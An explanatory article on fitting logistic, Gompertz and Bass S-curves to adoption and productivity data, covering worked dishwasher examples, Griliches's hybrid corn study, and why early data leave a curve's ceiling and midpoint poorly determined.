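# Using technological S-curves to judge where productivity growth stands

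## What an S-curve is and what it is meant to tell us about productivity

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Many technologies spread in roughly this way, with a few people adopting them at first, most people following within a fairly short time, and hardly anyone left to adopt them after that. A large new technology can speed up the growth of output per hour of work, but perhaps only for a time, and forecasters use the S-curve to judge whether the economy is early in that effect, midway through it or near its end. Faster growth lies ahead if the economy is early in the effect, but growth is about to fade if it is near the end, even though output per hour may be at a record high.

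*Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares recent US figures with the start of the computer and internet boom of the 1990s. Its conclusions are cautious, partly because a boom is hard to recognise while it is happening. When they ran their statistical model on data ending in 1997, it did not show with certainty that a period of high growth had begun, though in hindsight one clearly had.

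Central bankers care where productivity growth stands because faster growth lets an economy produce more without pushing up prices. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) warned that policymakers in the 1970s overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold. The Federal Reserve now has a Productivity and Jobs Task Force. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, its charge includes the economic effect of new general-purpose technologies, which are technologies, such as electricity or computing, that most of the economy uses and that prompt further inventions.

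### The logistic curve

The commonest S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 as a model of population growth. It follows from one assumption about speed. Let y be the thing that grows, say the percentage of households that own a dishwasher, and let t be time in years. Then

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

The left side is the rise in y per year. On the right, k·y makes that rise proportional to what already exists. For example, the more households own a dishwasher, the more of their neighbours see one and want one. The bracket slows the rise as y gets closer to L, the ceiling where the curve flattens out. It is the fraction of the ceiling still to fill, so it is close to 1 while y is small and shrinks to 0 as y approaches L.

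Copying is only one process that can produce an S-curve. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, also describe one in which households differ in taste and each buys once the product is good enough, or cheap enough, to meet its own threshold. Most thresholds lie near the middle of the range, so a product that keeps improving gains a few buyers, then many, then the few who remain. We therefore can't tell from an S-shaped sales record alone which process produced it.

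To get from the assumption to the curve, first gather everything that involves y on one side, as in Lumen Learning's *Solving the Logistic Differential Equation*:

L / (y·(L − y)) dy = k dt

The fraction on the left splits into 1/y + 1/(L − y), and integrating both sides then gives

ln( y / (L − y) ) = k·t + C

where C is a constant that fixes the curve's place in time. Call t0 the moment when y is exactly half of L. At that moment y/(L − y) equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so C must equal −k·t0. Undoing the logarithm and solving for y leaves the usual formula:

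y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

The date t0 has a second property, which explains most of the interest in it. The yearly rise is k times the amount already reached times the fraction still to go. That product is zero at the bottom, zero at the top, and largest halfway, where it equals k·L/4. So t0, the midpoint, is also the date at which the curve climbs fastest. (Other S-curves can put the fastest point below or above half the ceiling.)

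The first column of values in the table has a ceiling of 100, a steepness k of 0.5 and a midpoint in year 10. Each of the other columns changes one of these parameters to show its effect.

| Year | L = 100, k = 0.5, t0 = 10 | Ceiling halved (L = 50) | Steepness halved (k = 0.25) | Midpoint five years later (t0 = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
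| 10 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 7.6 |
| 15 | 92.4 | 46.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 99.3 | 49.7 | 92.4 | 92.4 |

Halving the ceiling of an S-curve halves every value without changing the timing. Moving the midpoint shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Halving the steepness stretches the curve around the same midpoint, so the rise begins sooner and ends later.

Early growth is nearly exponential because the brake has little effect. In year 0 of the first column the bracket is 0.993, so y grows at almost the full rate k. An exponential curve with the same start and no brake would reach 8.2 in year 5, against 7.6 for the logistic, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could easily hide. By year 10 the exponential is at 99 and the logistic at 50. By year 15 the exponential has passed 1,200, twelve times the number of possible users. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving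 badly*, call the brake the damping term and stress that early data carry very little information about it, which causes most of the trouble with S-curve forecasts.

A falling percentage growth rate does not show that a technology has passed its midpoint, because the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls throughout. In the first column, it is about 50% a year at the start, 46% in year 5 and 25% at the midpoint. The number of points gained per year rises until the midpoint, from 0.3 in year 0 to 3.5 in year 5 and 12.5 in year 10.

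The ceiling can also move. Kleidon, Lesch and Conser (2025), in *Electricity in international comparison*, treated the spread of solar and wind power as logistic, with a country's total electricity use as the ceiling. Over the past quarter of a century, that total has stayed near 600 terawatt-hours a year in Germany but has risen from just over 1,000 to more than 10,000 in China. To deal with this, they used solar and wind's share of the total, which cannot exceed 100%. This is sensible, but it assumes that the two could eventually supply all electricity, which the data so far cannot confirm.

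### Labour productivity, total factor productivity and the trend

Labour productivity is real output (output adjusted for price changes) per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes both, and its *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains them with three imaginary firms that dig trenches. Alice has ten workers with hand tools, who dig a mile a day. Bob has two workers who dig the same distance with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's. But the excavator costs as much as eight more workers would, so Alice and Bob spend the same to dig the same trench, and their TFP is equal. Carlos also has two workers and an excavator, but they dig a mile and a half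 a day, perhaps because of better scheduling or more skilful operators. His TFP is 50% higher than Bob's.

According to the BLS handbook, *Office of Productivity and Technology*, growth in labour productivity is approximately the sum of TFP growth, a contribution from capital deepening (more capital per hour worked) and a contribution from a more skilled and experienced workforce. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that labour productivity in US private business outside farming grew 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2025. TFP contributed 0.9 percentage points, capital 0.9 and the workforce 0.3, which don't add up exactly because of rounding. An economy that buys a great many excavators will therefore see good growth in labour productivity before anyone has learned to use them as Carlos does. TFP is closer to what people mean by technical progress, but statisticians calculate it by subtraction,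 so it also includes economies of scale, shifts of resources between firms and whatever else the measured inputs leave out.

Both series fluctuate. Musalem noted that US labour productivity growth was strong in the middle of 2025, then fell to 1.6% in the last three months of that year and 0.8% in the next three. Technology did not get worse over those months. Forecasters want to know trend growth, the underlying rate without short-run swings, which they have to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. One way is to smooth the series. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, a commentary on the US figures, does this with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard formula that splits a series into a smooth long-term part and a short-term cycle. Abdelrahman and Foerster instead assumed that the trend holds steady for years and then switches between a high and a low rate, and they calculated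 the probability of being in each. The choice of method matters because a smoothed trend can show the gradual rise and fall in growth that an S-curve would imply, while a model with only two rates cannot.

### Three different things called "the S-curve"

An S-curve can show how many people use a technology, how well it performs, or how much the economy produces per hour worked. Because all three are called S-curves, a writer can switch from one to another mid-argument without anyone noticing.

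The evidence for an S-shape is best for adoption, the share of possible users, firms or tasks that use a technology. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes the S-curve as a stable feature of nearly all technology adoption. Woo and Magee collected US figures for 18 products, from the automobile to the MRI scanner, and their data fit the lower half of the S rather well. On average, adoption rose by 1.0 percentage point a year until it reached 10% of the market, by 3.8 points a year from 10% to 30%, and by 5.4 points a year from 30% to 50%.

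Performance means how well a technology does its job, for instance how many transistors fit on a chip or how much power a motor gives per kilogram. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) treats performance as growing exponentially, at a roughly constant rate that ranges from 3.1% a year in some fields to 65% in others. Woo and Magee tested whether improvement slows as a product spreads by comparing the yearly rate of improvement over the period up to 10% adoption with the rate over the longer period up to 50%. The rate was lower over the longer period for ten products and higher for eight, about what chance would give. They concluded that products eventually spread more slowly because the market fills up, while the technology goes on improving. The test is too weak to fully support that conclusion, because the longer period contains the shorter one, which blurs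 any slowdown, and because 50% adoption is only halfway up the curve if everyone eventually buys. Still, their graphs show no visible bend either.

The performance and adoption curves can also diverge at the beginning. Benson and Magee proposed that adoption takes off at about the time a new technology's performance overtakes the old one's. They tested this by comparing how much music and video could be delivered per dollar over the internet with how much could be delivered by mailing CDs and DVDs. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a technology can improve quickly for years while almost nobody uses it.

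Productivity is the measure least directly tied to the technology itself. Output per hour depends on how many firms have adopted the technology, how much each use saves, and how much of the economy's work it affects. It also depends on everything else happening in the economy, so any ceiling applies to one technology's contribution, not to productivity as a whole. Firms may have to retrain people and reorganize work before they see a gain, so productivity can lag adoption by years. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

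AI is now at a different point on each curve. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they think 4–5% a year is a reasonable guess for economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years and 10% is extremely unlikely. Adoption is rising fast from a low base. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that the share of large listed US companies with deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. The same study found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee, but that is a rough proxy for output per hour, and a real effect could be hard to detect with so few deep adopters. For the economy as a whole, the Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect on productivity growth has been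 small so far. The claim that AI is "early on the S-curve" may therefore be right about adoption by firms, but that would not show where the models are on their own curve.

The usual reasons for expecting a curve to flatten also differ from one curve to the next. Adoption slows when few people are left to adopt. Once nearly every household has a refrigerator, shops sell mostly replacements. Performance can reach a physical limit, since no wind turbine can extract more energy than the wind carries. For productivity, the main reason is diminishing returns. Firms tend to use a new tool first where it saves the most work, and each further use saves less. A third excavator would not help Bob's two workers. These are good reasons to think a ceiling exists, but they are not enough to work out how high it is. A tool that ends up doing a fifth of the economy's tasks can look much the same in its first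 years as one that ends up doing most of them.

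## How an S-curve is fitted to data

Fitting an S-curve means finding the ceiling, steepness and midpoint that bring the curve as close as possible to a set of observations. Software does this in a fraction of a second. The result depends mostly on what the forecaster decides beforehand, including what to measure, which S-shaped formula to use, and whether to set the ceiling or estimate it from the data. After fitting, it is useful to examine closely the observations that the curve fits poorly.

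### Yearly figures or a running total

The same revenue data can yield opposite forecasts, depending on whether an S-curve is fitted to quarterly or cumulative figures. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, tried both with Microsoft's inflation-adjusted revenue. The logistic curve fitted to quarterly revenue rises to a ceiling and stays there, which implies that Microsoft will keep earning its maximum indefinitely. The curve fitted to cumulative revenue also levels off, but a total that stops rising means no new revenue, so this fit implies that quarterly revenue will peak at the curve's midpoint and then fall towards zero.

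Modis preferred the cumulative version and thought Microsoft might have filled about half its niche, which would have put peak revenue at around 2007. Revenue has since grown several times over. He had allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became, in his biological terms, a different species. Its move into renting out computing power may count as such a change, but an exception that broad would excuse almost any failed forecast.

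The running total makes sense for something that fills up, such as first purchases of a dishwasher, but Modis would not use it for the internet or the world's population. Sandberg and colleagues say it is nearly always better for numerical stability because it is smoother. Some of that smoothness, though, comes only from adding the years together. An odd year stays in every later total, so a close fit to a running total is less impressive than it looks.

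The same problem arises with productivity, because the level of output per hour is roughly a running total of past growth. If a forecaster fits an S-curve to the level, the extra growth must rise and then vanish, while if they fit it to the growth rate, growth climbs to a higher rate and stays there. So a forecaster who fits the level has assumed that a boom is temporary before looking at the data.

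### The straight-line method

When the forecaster already knows the ceiling, fitting a logistic curve is nearly a job for a ruler, thanks to an equation from the derivation of the logistic formula:

ln( y / (L − y) ) = k·(t − t0)

The left side, called the logit, is the logarithm of the ratio of the part already filled to the part still empty. Plotted against time, it gives a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the midpoint.

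Suppose that dishwashers reach 3, 7, 13, 25 and 40% of households in years 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that the ceiling is 80% because the other homes have no room for one. In year 0, 3% of households have a dishwasher and another 77% could still get one. The ratio of these shares is 0.039, and its natural logarithm, the logit, is −3.25. The table gives the logits for the other years, along with those calculated using two wrong ceilings.

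| Year | Owners (% of households) | Logit, ceiling 80 | Logit, ceiling 50 | Logit, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −3.25 | −2.75 | −3.48 |
| 2 | 7 | −2.34 | −1.82 | −2.59 |
| 4 | 13 | −1.64 | −1.05 | −1.90 |
| 6 | 25 | −0.79 | 0.00 | −1.10 |
| 8 | 40 | 0.00 | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Slope k | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Midpoint t0 | | 8.0 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| Forecast for year 12 (%) | | 67 | 48 | 76 |

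The line is usually fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. For the ceiling of 80, multiplying each logit by the signed distance of its year from the middle year, 4, and adding the results gives 16.1. Dividing this by the sum of the squared distances from year 4, which is 40, gives a slope of 0.40. The line passes through the average point, which is −1.60 in year 4, so it reaches zero 1.60/0.40 = 4 years later, in year 8.

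The same five observations put the midpoint more than two years in the past if the ceiling is 50, now if it is 80, and a year away if it is 100. The answer to whether the spread of dishwashers has peaked therefore depends on the assumed ceiling.

A wrong ceiling bends the points away from a straight line. If the ceiling is too low, the gap between it and the latest observations shrinks too fast, and the points bend upwards. If it is too high, they bend downwards. But the bend can be slight. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.999 with the right ceiling, 0.998 with a ceiling of 100 and 0.988 with a ceiling of 50. Many people would take even 0.988 for an excellent fit.

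The logit also magnifies errors at the two ends of the curve. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) warns readers of this effect in its own graphs. If the survey in year 0 had found 2% instead of 3%, the logit would have been 0.42 lower, which is as much as it grows in a year. A one-point error in year 8 changes it by only 0.05.

### Hybrid corn

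Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, used the straight-line method to study how American farmers switched to hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines and which yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. His data were the percentage of corn acreage under hybrids in each state and year. He chose each ceiling by eye, plotting the percentages on graph paper ruled so that a logistic curve comes out straight and varying the ceiling until the points lined up. He then dropped the observations below 5% or above 95% of the ceiling, where percentage errors can be very large, and fitted a least-squares line to the rest. He did this for 31 states and 132 smaller districts.

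Three numbers now described each state's whole history: the origin, which is the date when farmers reached 10% of the ceiling, the slope k, and the ceiling itself. Iowa had an origin of about 1936, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%. Georgia had an origin of about 1948, a slope of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80%. Farmers go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years at a slope of 1, and in eight years at a slope of 0.5. The midpoint comes 2.2/k years after the origin, which is about two years in Iowa and more than four in Georgia.

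Griliches then tried to explain the origin, slope and ceiling. He argued that the origin depended on the seed producers, who had to breed new varieties for each area and went first where they expected the most profit. Southern farmers looked slow to adopt hybrids largely because good ones did not exist for them until the mid-1940s. The slope and the ceiling depended on what farmers stood to gain. Corn yields before hybrids and the corn acreage of the average farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in slopes between states and about 70% of the variation in ceilings. His evidence on origins is weaker because the measures of market size and cost overlapped so much that he could not separate their effects, and he relied partly on conversations with seed company executives.

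If profit sets the ceiling, the ceiling can move. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, said that better hybrids or a better market for corn would change it. He thought the South was then heading for about 70 to 80%, but three years earlier he had fitted ceilings of 53% for Louisiana and 60% for Mississippi and South Carolina. Either those ceilings had risen or the fits had been too low, and we can't tell which from the curves.

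He also pointed out that a sum of logistic curves is not usually logistic. If districts switch at different times, total adoption climbs more gradually than adoption in most of the districts. Illinois as a whole had a slope of 0.79, while seven of the nine districts he fitted there had slopes between 0.91 and 1.18. National adoption figures for other technologies mix early places and industries with late ones, so a gradual national curve may hide abrupt changes in individual places and industries.

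Griliches called the choice of formula somewhat arbitrary and treated the logistic as a way to summarize data, a little more sophisticated than an average. That was enough for his purposes because most of the Corn Belt had already finished switching to hybrid corn, so he could see where adoption had stopped. Modis regards well-established logistic growth as the result of a natural law. Forecasting an unfinished curve requires something closer to Modis's law, or at least a good reason to expect a particular ceiling.

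### Substitution and the ceiling of 100%

One way to get a ceiling is to assume that the new technology will replace the old one completely. In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) made this their main assumption for any new product that has already taken a few per cent of a market from an old one. If f is the new product's share, the ceiling is 1, and the logit becomes ln(f/(1 − f)), often called the Fisher–Pry transformation. Only the slope and the midpoint remain to estimate. Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted a wide variety of cases remarkably well, with examples including steel, paints and turpentine.

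Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended the model from two competitors to several, to cover wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power at once. The fit was consistently good across the roughly 300 examples they worked through. From these fits they forecast a fairly rapid end for coal and a negligible role for solar energy over the next 50 years. By 2024, according to Kleidon and colleagues, solar and wind together produced more of Germany's electricity than fossil fuels did, and fossil-fuel generation in China was still growing. Electricity is only part of energy use, but neither development looks much like the forecast. The good fit to past shares did not show that the next substitution would run at the usual speed.

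### Letting the data choose the ceiling

If the ceiling is unknown, nonlinear least squares can estimate it together with the steepness and the midpoint. The method adjusts all three to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between observed and fitted values. It fits the observations directly, so it needs no logit transformation. With the five dishwasher figures, it gives a ceiling of about 80 and a midpoint in year 8.

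That result depends on an assumption about errors. Ordinary least squares treats a miss of one percentage point the same in year 0 and in year 8, which suits data that scatter about the curve by the same amount throughout. But the scatter may be proportional, say around 5% of the value. The usual remedy is to fit the logarithms, so that a 5% miss counts the same everywhere.

Under constant errors, a 5% miss is 2 points in year 8 but 0.15 points in year 0, so after squaring, the year 8 miss counts about 180 times as much. Under proportional errors the two misses count equally, so the early years affect the curve's shape far more. With proportional errors, the dishwasher figures give a ceiling of about 75 and a midpoint at year 7.7. These differ little from the constant-error results only because the invented figures follow an S-curve so closely.

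Chi-square fitting covers both cases. It divides each miss by the uncertainty of that observation before squaring:

χ² = Σ ( (observed − fitted) / σ )²

where σ is the typical size of the error in that observation. If σ is the same everywhere, the result is ordinary least squares, and if σ grows with the value, the result is close to a fit on logarithms. Modis thinks this is the best method, because it also gives confidence levels for the forecast, but he admits that forecasters can usually only guess σ. When he returned to data on AIDS victims in the United States ten years later, he found that the old figures had changed by up to 80%. Even a perfect record does not solve the problem. Everyone knows that there were no Nobel prizes in some years of the Second World War, yet those zeros lie far below the trend, and σ has to reflect the scatter around the trend. Modis tries several weightings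 and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, usually one that favours recent points, to offset a general tendency of fits to place the ceiling too low.

Lee, Lu and Horng (1992), in *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models*, left less to the forecaster's judgement. They fitted adoption data directly, allowed the errors of different years to depend on each other, and added a power transformation, which can make the assumed size of the errors constant, proportional to the level of adoption, or something in between.

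### The Gompertz and Bass curves

The Gompertz curve, which biologists have used for the growth of plants and animals, has the formula

y = L·exp( −exp( −k(t − t0) ) )

At t0 the inner exponential of the Gompertz curve equals 1, so y = L/e. The midpoint, where the curve climbs fastest, is therefore at about 37% of the ceiling rather than half. The percentage growth rate at any moment is k·exp(−k(t − t0)), so k is the rate at which growth fades, not the early growth rate. With k at 0.2, each year's percentage growth is about 18% lower than the year before. A forecaster who chooses this curve assumes that the force behind growth weakens steadily, as it might if the easiest buyers or the cheapest improvements come first. Growth slows early, and the curve has a long upper tail. If adoption is climbing fastest at 20% of households, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 40% and the Gompertz curve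 a ceiling of 54%.

The Bass curve comes from marketing. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, wanted to predict first purchases of new household goods, and based the model on two kinds of behaviour, innovation and imitation. Some people buy without regard to what others have done, while others are more likely to buy as the number of owners grows. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, gives the equation for the chance that someone who has not yet bought will buy now. With the ceiling written as L, it is

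chance of buying = p + q·y/L

where p is the strength of innovation and q the strength of imitation. Multiplying this chance by the number of people still to buy, L − y, gives the sales per year, and solving for y with t counted from the launch gives

y = L·(1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·exp(−(p + q)t))

Sales peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), when the share of the ceiling reached is 1/2 − p/(2q). With p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, the peak comes after about seven years, at 47.5% of the ceiling. As the innovators' influence, p, gets smaller, the share at the peak moves closer to half, and when p is zero the equation becomes the logistic one. If p is larger than q, sales fall from the first day and the curve has no S shape.

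Bass applied the model to eleven consumer durables and reported good predictions of the size and date of the sales peak. He also made a long-range forecast for colour television. The eleven tests used historical data, and matching past sales is easier than predicting future ones.

The Bass curve is easy to estimate because sales per year equal pL + (q − p)y − (q/L)y², where y is total sales so far. An ordinary least squares regression of each year's sales on y and y² therefore gives p, q and L. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance* proposed instead choosing the parameters that make the observed sales most probable. This method beat ordinary least squares on eight products and also gave standard errors, which measure how uncertain each parameter is. For a product with little or no sales history, *The Bass Model*, a teaching text, suggests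 surveying customers or borrowing parameters from similar products. According to *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of the field, later researchers have added prices, successive product generations and random shocks to the model.

### Choosing between curves

Fitting several curves and keeping the one that comes closest is risky, as the five dishwasher figures show. Under proportional errors, a Gompertz curve with a free ceiling has a sum of squared errors about a third smaller than a logistic curve, but its ceiling is around 700% of households, which is impossible. If the figures had been revenue or output, which have no natural limit, the ceiling would not have been obviously wrong.

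Researchers have compared how well different curves forecast since at least Young's *Technological growth curves: A competition of forecasting models* (1993). *Forecasting with growth curves* (Meade and Islam, 1995) tested 17 models on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries, scoring the forecasts over the last 10 or 11 years of data. The simple logistic and Gompertz curves forecast better than the more complex ones. Extra parameters let a curve fit past data more closely, including accidents that do not recur.

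Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models and divided them into three classes according to when the midpoint comes. They then generated artificial data, so that they knew the right answer, and checked whether a forecaster could have found it. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the single best one. Sandberg and colleagues quote their conclusion that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". Meade and Islam suggested combining the forecasts of several models instead of relying on one, but averaging will not help if all the models put the ceiling in the wrong place.

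The residuals, the gaps between the observations and the curve, reveal more about the fit than a single score does. If the curve is right, they should scatter randomly above and below it. With a ceiling of 50, the dishwasher points lie above the line in years 0 and 2, below it in years 4 and 6, and above it again in year 8, which is the upward bend in another form. Five points are too few to prove much, but a similar pattern across twenty would be hard to attribute to chance. Griliches cautioned readers about his own high R² values because he had calculated them on the logits and left out the extreme observations.

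A stricter check is to leave out the last few observations, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the ones left out. Meade and Islam (2001), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, concluded from the literature that short-term forecasts are a good guide to whether a model is appropriate. Such forecasts distinguish better between curves whose predictions are further apart. In the dishwasher example, ceilings of 50, 80 and 100% imply ownership of 45, 55 and 60% in year 10. Two more years of data would probably rule out the lowest ceiling, but a survey error of two or three percentage points could easily leave both of the others plausible.

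## Why early data do not fix the midpoint or the ceiling

The dishwasher data reached the midpoint of their curve but still left the ceiling uncertain. A forecaster trying to tell whether a boom is starting usually has less data, perhaps the first 5 or 10% of the curve. The logistic formula has three unknowns (the growth rate, the midpoint and the ceiling), and so little data cannot determine all three.

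### What the early years reveal

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

is very large. With k = 0.5 and t0 = 10 it is 148 in year 0, so the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves

y ≈ L·exp(−k·t0)·exp(k·t)

Well before the midpoint t0, a logistic curve with ceiling L is nearly the same as exponential growth at rate k from a starting level of L·exp(−k·t0). On a graph of the logarithm of y against time, this growth is a straight line whose slope gives k and whose height at time zero gives the starting level. The line can't determine L and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel out in the starting level. For example, doubling L and moving t0 later by ln(2)/k years, which is 1.39 years when k is 0.5, leaves the starting level unchanged.

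The table follows three technologies with the same steepness, 0.5, and the same starting level. The figures are millions of users.

| Year | L = 100, t0 = 10 | L = 200, t0 = 11.39 | L = 1,000, t0 = 14.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 27 | 31 | 35 |
| 10 | 50 | 67 | 91 |
| 15 | 92 | 172 | 549 |

The third technology will end up with ten times as many users as the first, yet in year 5 it is only 7% ahead.

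A logistic curve falls below its early exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so the gap is at first small enough for noise to hide. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, k, from the same data, and an exponential with a slightly lower k reproduces most of the gap. For example, an exponential with a growth rate of 0.486 instead of 0.5 matches the first column in years 0 and 5 and stays within about 2% of it in between.

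### Identifiable in principle

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited observations would be enough, in principle, to tell different sets of its parameters apart. The logistic curve is identifiable, and so are some of its relatives. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* shows that perfect case counts would be enough to work out the final size of an epidemic that followed a more general version of the curve. For the plain logistic, three perfect readings are enough.

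Three early readings are not enough to fix the ceiling if they are even slightly wrong. In years 1, 3 and 5, the first technology in the table has 1.099, 2.931 and 7.586 million users, and solving the formula for those values gives a ceiling of about 100 million. If the count for year 3 is 1% too high, the calculated ceiling is 62 million. If it is 1% too low, the ceiling is 286 million. If it is 2% too low, the formula gives no ceiling, because the percentage growth rate seems to be rising, which is inconsistent with any ceiling.

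More readings average out some of the noise, but in the early years they mostly improve the estimate of k. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* fitted a logistic curve to 22 simulated measurements from the first five days of growth of spheroids, which are small balls of cells. It found that their maximum size, the curve's ceiling, was "one-sided identifiable", meaning that the measurements showed the maximum was larger than any size reached so far but put no upper limit on it.

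### A brake that has not yet come on

Better measurement would not remove the whole problem, according to Sandberg and colleagues. They replace the bracket in the logistic equation with a general brake, H:

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y

Here H can be any function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic case, H is 1 − y/L, which begins to fall with the first user, so early data contain a faint trace of the ceiling. But whatever slows real growth may not act this early.

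Suppose that H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and then declines. Growth is exponential up to that point, so two such curves that differ only in their ceilings are identical until the lower one reaches half its ceiling. A forecaster could not tell them apart even with infinitely many perfect observations from before then, so the curves are strictly unidentifiable from early data.

Such a brake is plausible wherever the first users differ from later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an infection in a population with a small group (10%) and a large one (90%). In one version, 80% of the large group was immune. In the other, nobody in the large group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious. Total cases were the same in both versions for about 18 days, then diverged sharply. If the first firms to buy a technology are mostly those that already employ many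 engineers, their enthusiasm may be an equally poor guide to what the rest of the economy will do.

Assuming a logistic curve lets us estimate the ceiling from early data, but only because the formula fixes how the later slowdown relates to early growth. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

Even when the formula is right, early data contain little information about the ceiling. If k and the starting level are held fixed, raising the ceiling L by 10% raises y by about 10% times the share of the ceiling already reached. That is 0.5% at a twentieth of the ceiling, 5% at the midpoint and 9% near the top. The derivatives in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* lead to nearly the same result. Sandberg and colleagues cite work by Daly and colleagues, which found that observations before about the midpoint are informative about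 k but nearly useless for estimating L, and that the opposite is true after it.

### Low-ceiling bias

Logistic curves fitted to early data usually put the ceiling too low and the midpoint too close to the present. Modis, who had fitted such curves two or three times a day for 22 years, wrote that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level. Because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, this puts the midpoint at today. When they repeatedly fitted a simulated outbreak as it progressed, the estimated midpoint kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint had arrived.

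Guessing that the ceiling is twice the current level has some basis. The current level is the only yardstick in early data, and under a standard assumption for a quantity of unknown scale, there is an even chance that the ceiling is less than twice as high. But a technology spends little time near the middle of its S-curve. With k at 0.5, it takes 6.5 years to go from 1% to 21% of its ceiling and only 1.6 years to go from 40% to 60%. Someone who looks at a technology on a random date is therefore unlikely to find it near its midpoint, although the fit will tend to put it there.

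The Bass model has a similar weakness. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last year of data. This is even lower than twice the current level, probably because Bass fits usually include years after the sales peak. They refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, when the observed share of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, the imitation parameter q fell by 10% and the innovation parameter p rose by 15%. If the same relation held for larger increases, a doubling of adopters would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40%.

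To test whether the estimates drifted because the Bass model was wrong for these products, Van den Bulte and Lilien fitted it to artificial data generated from the model itself. The estimates drifted by about as much as they had for the real products. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the imitation parameter q 30% too high. The researchers attributed the drift to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information to estimate that many parameters. Adding parameters to make the model more realistic increased the drift in the six innovations on which they tried it.

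The error does not always run in the same direction. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that Bass estimates drift in opposite directions depending on the skew of the underlying curve. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless the brake on growth is strong at the very beginning, in which case the estimate is better treated as an upper bound. A forecaster would have to know something about the brake to choose between the two.

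### How much of the curve is enough

Sandberg and colleagues simulated early data from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a steepness of 1 and its midpoint at time 0. They took five readings, at times −5 to −1, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The true values at those times are 0.007, 0.018, 0.047, 0.119 and 0.269, so only the last two are clearly above the noise. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. When they supplied the correct steepness, the average was 1.04.

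That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average of that range is 1, the correct ceiling, so a calculation that ignored the readings would have estimated it exactly. The estimates also varied more between runs when k was known (standard deviation 0.19) than when it was not (0.14).

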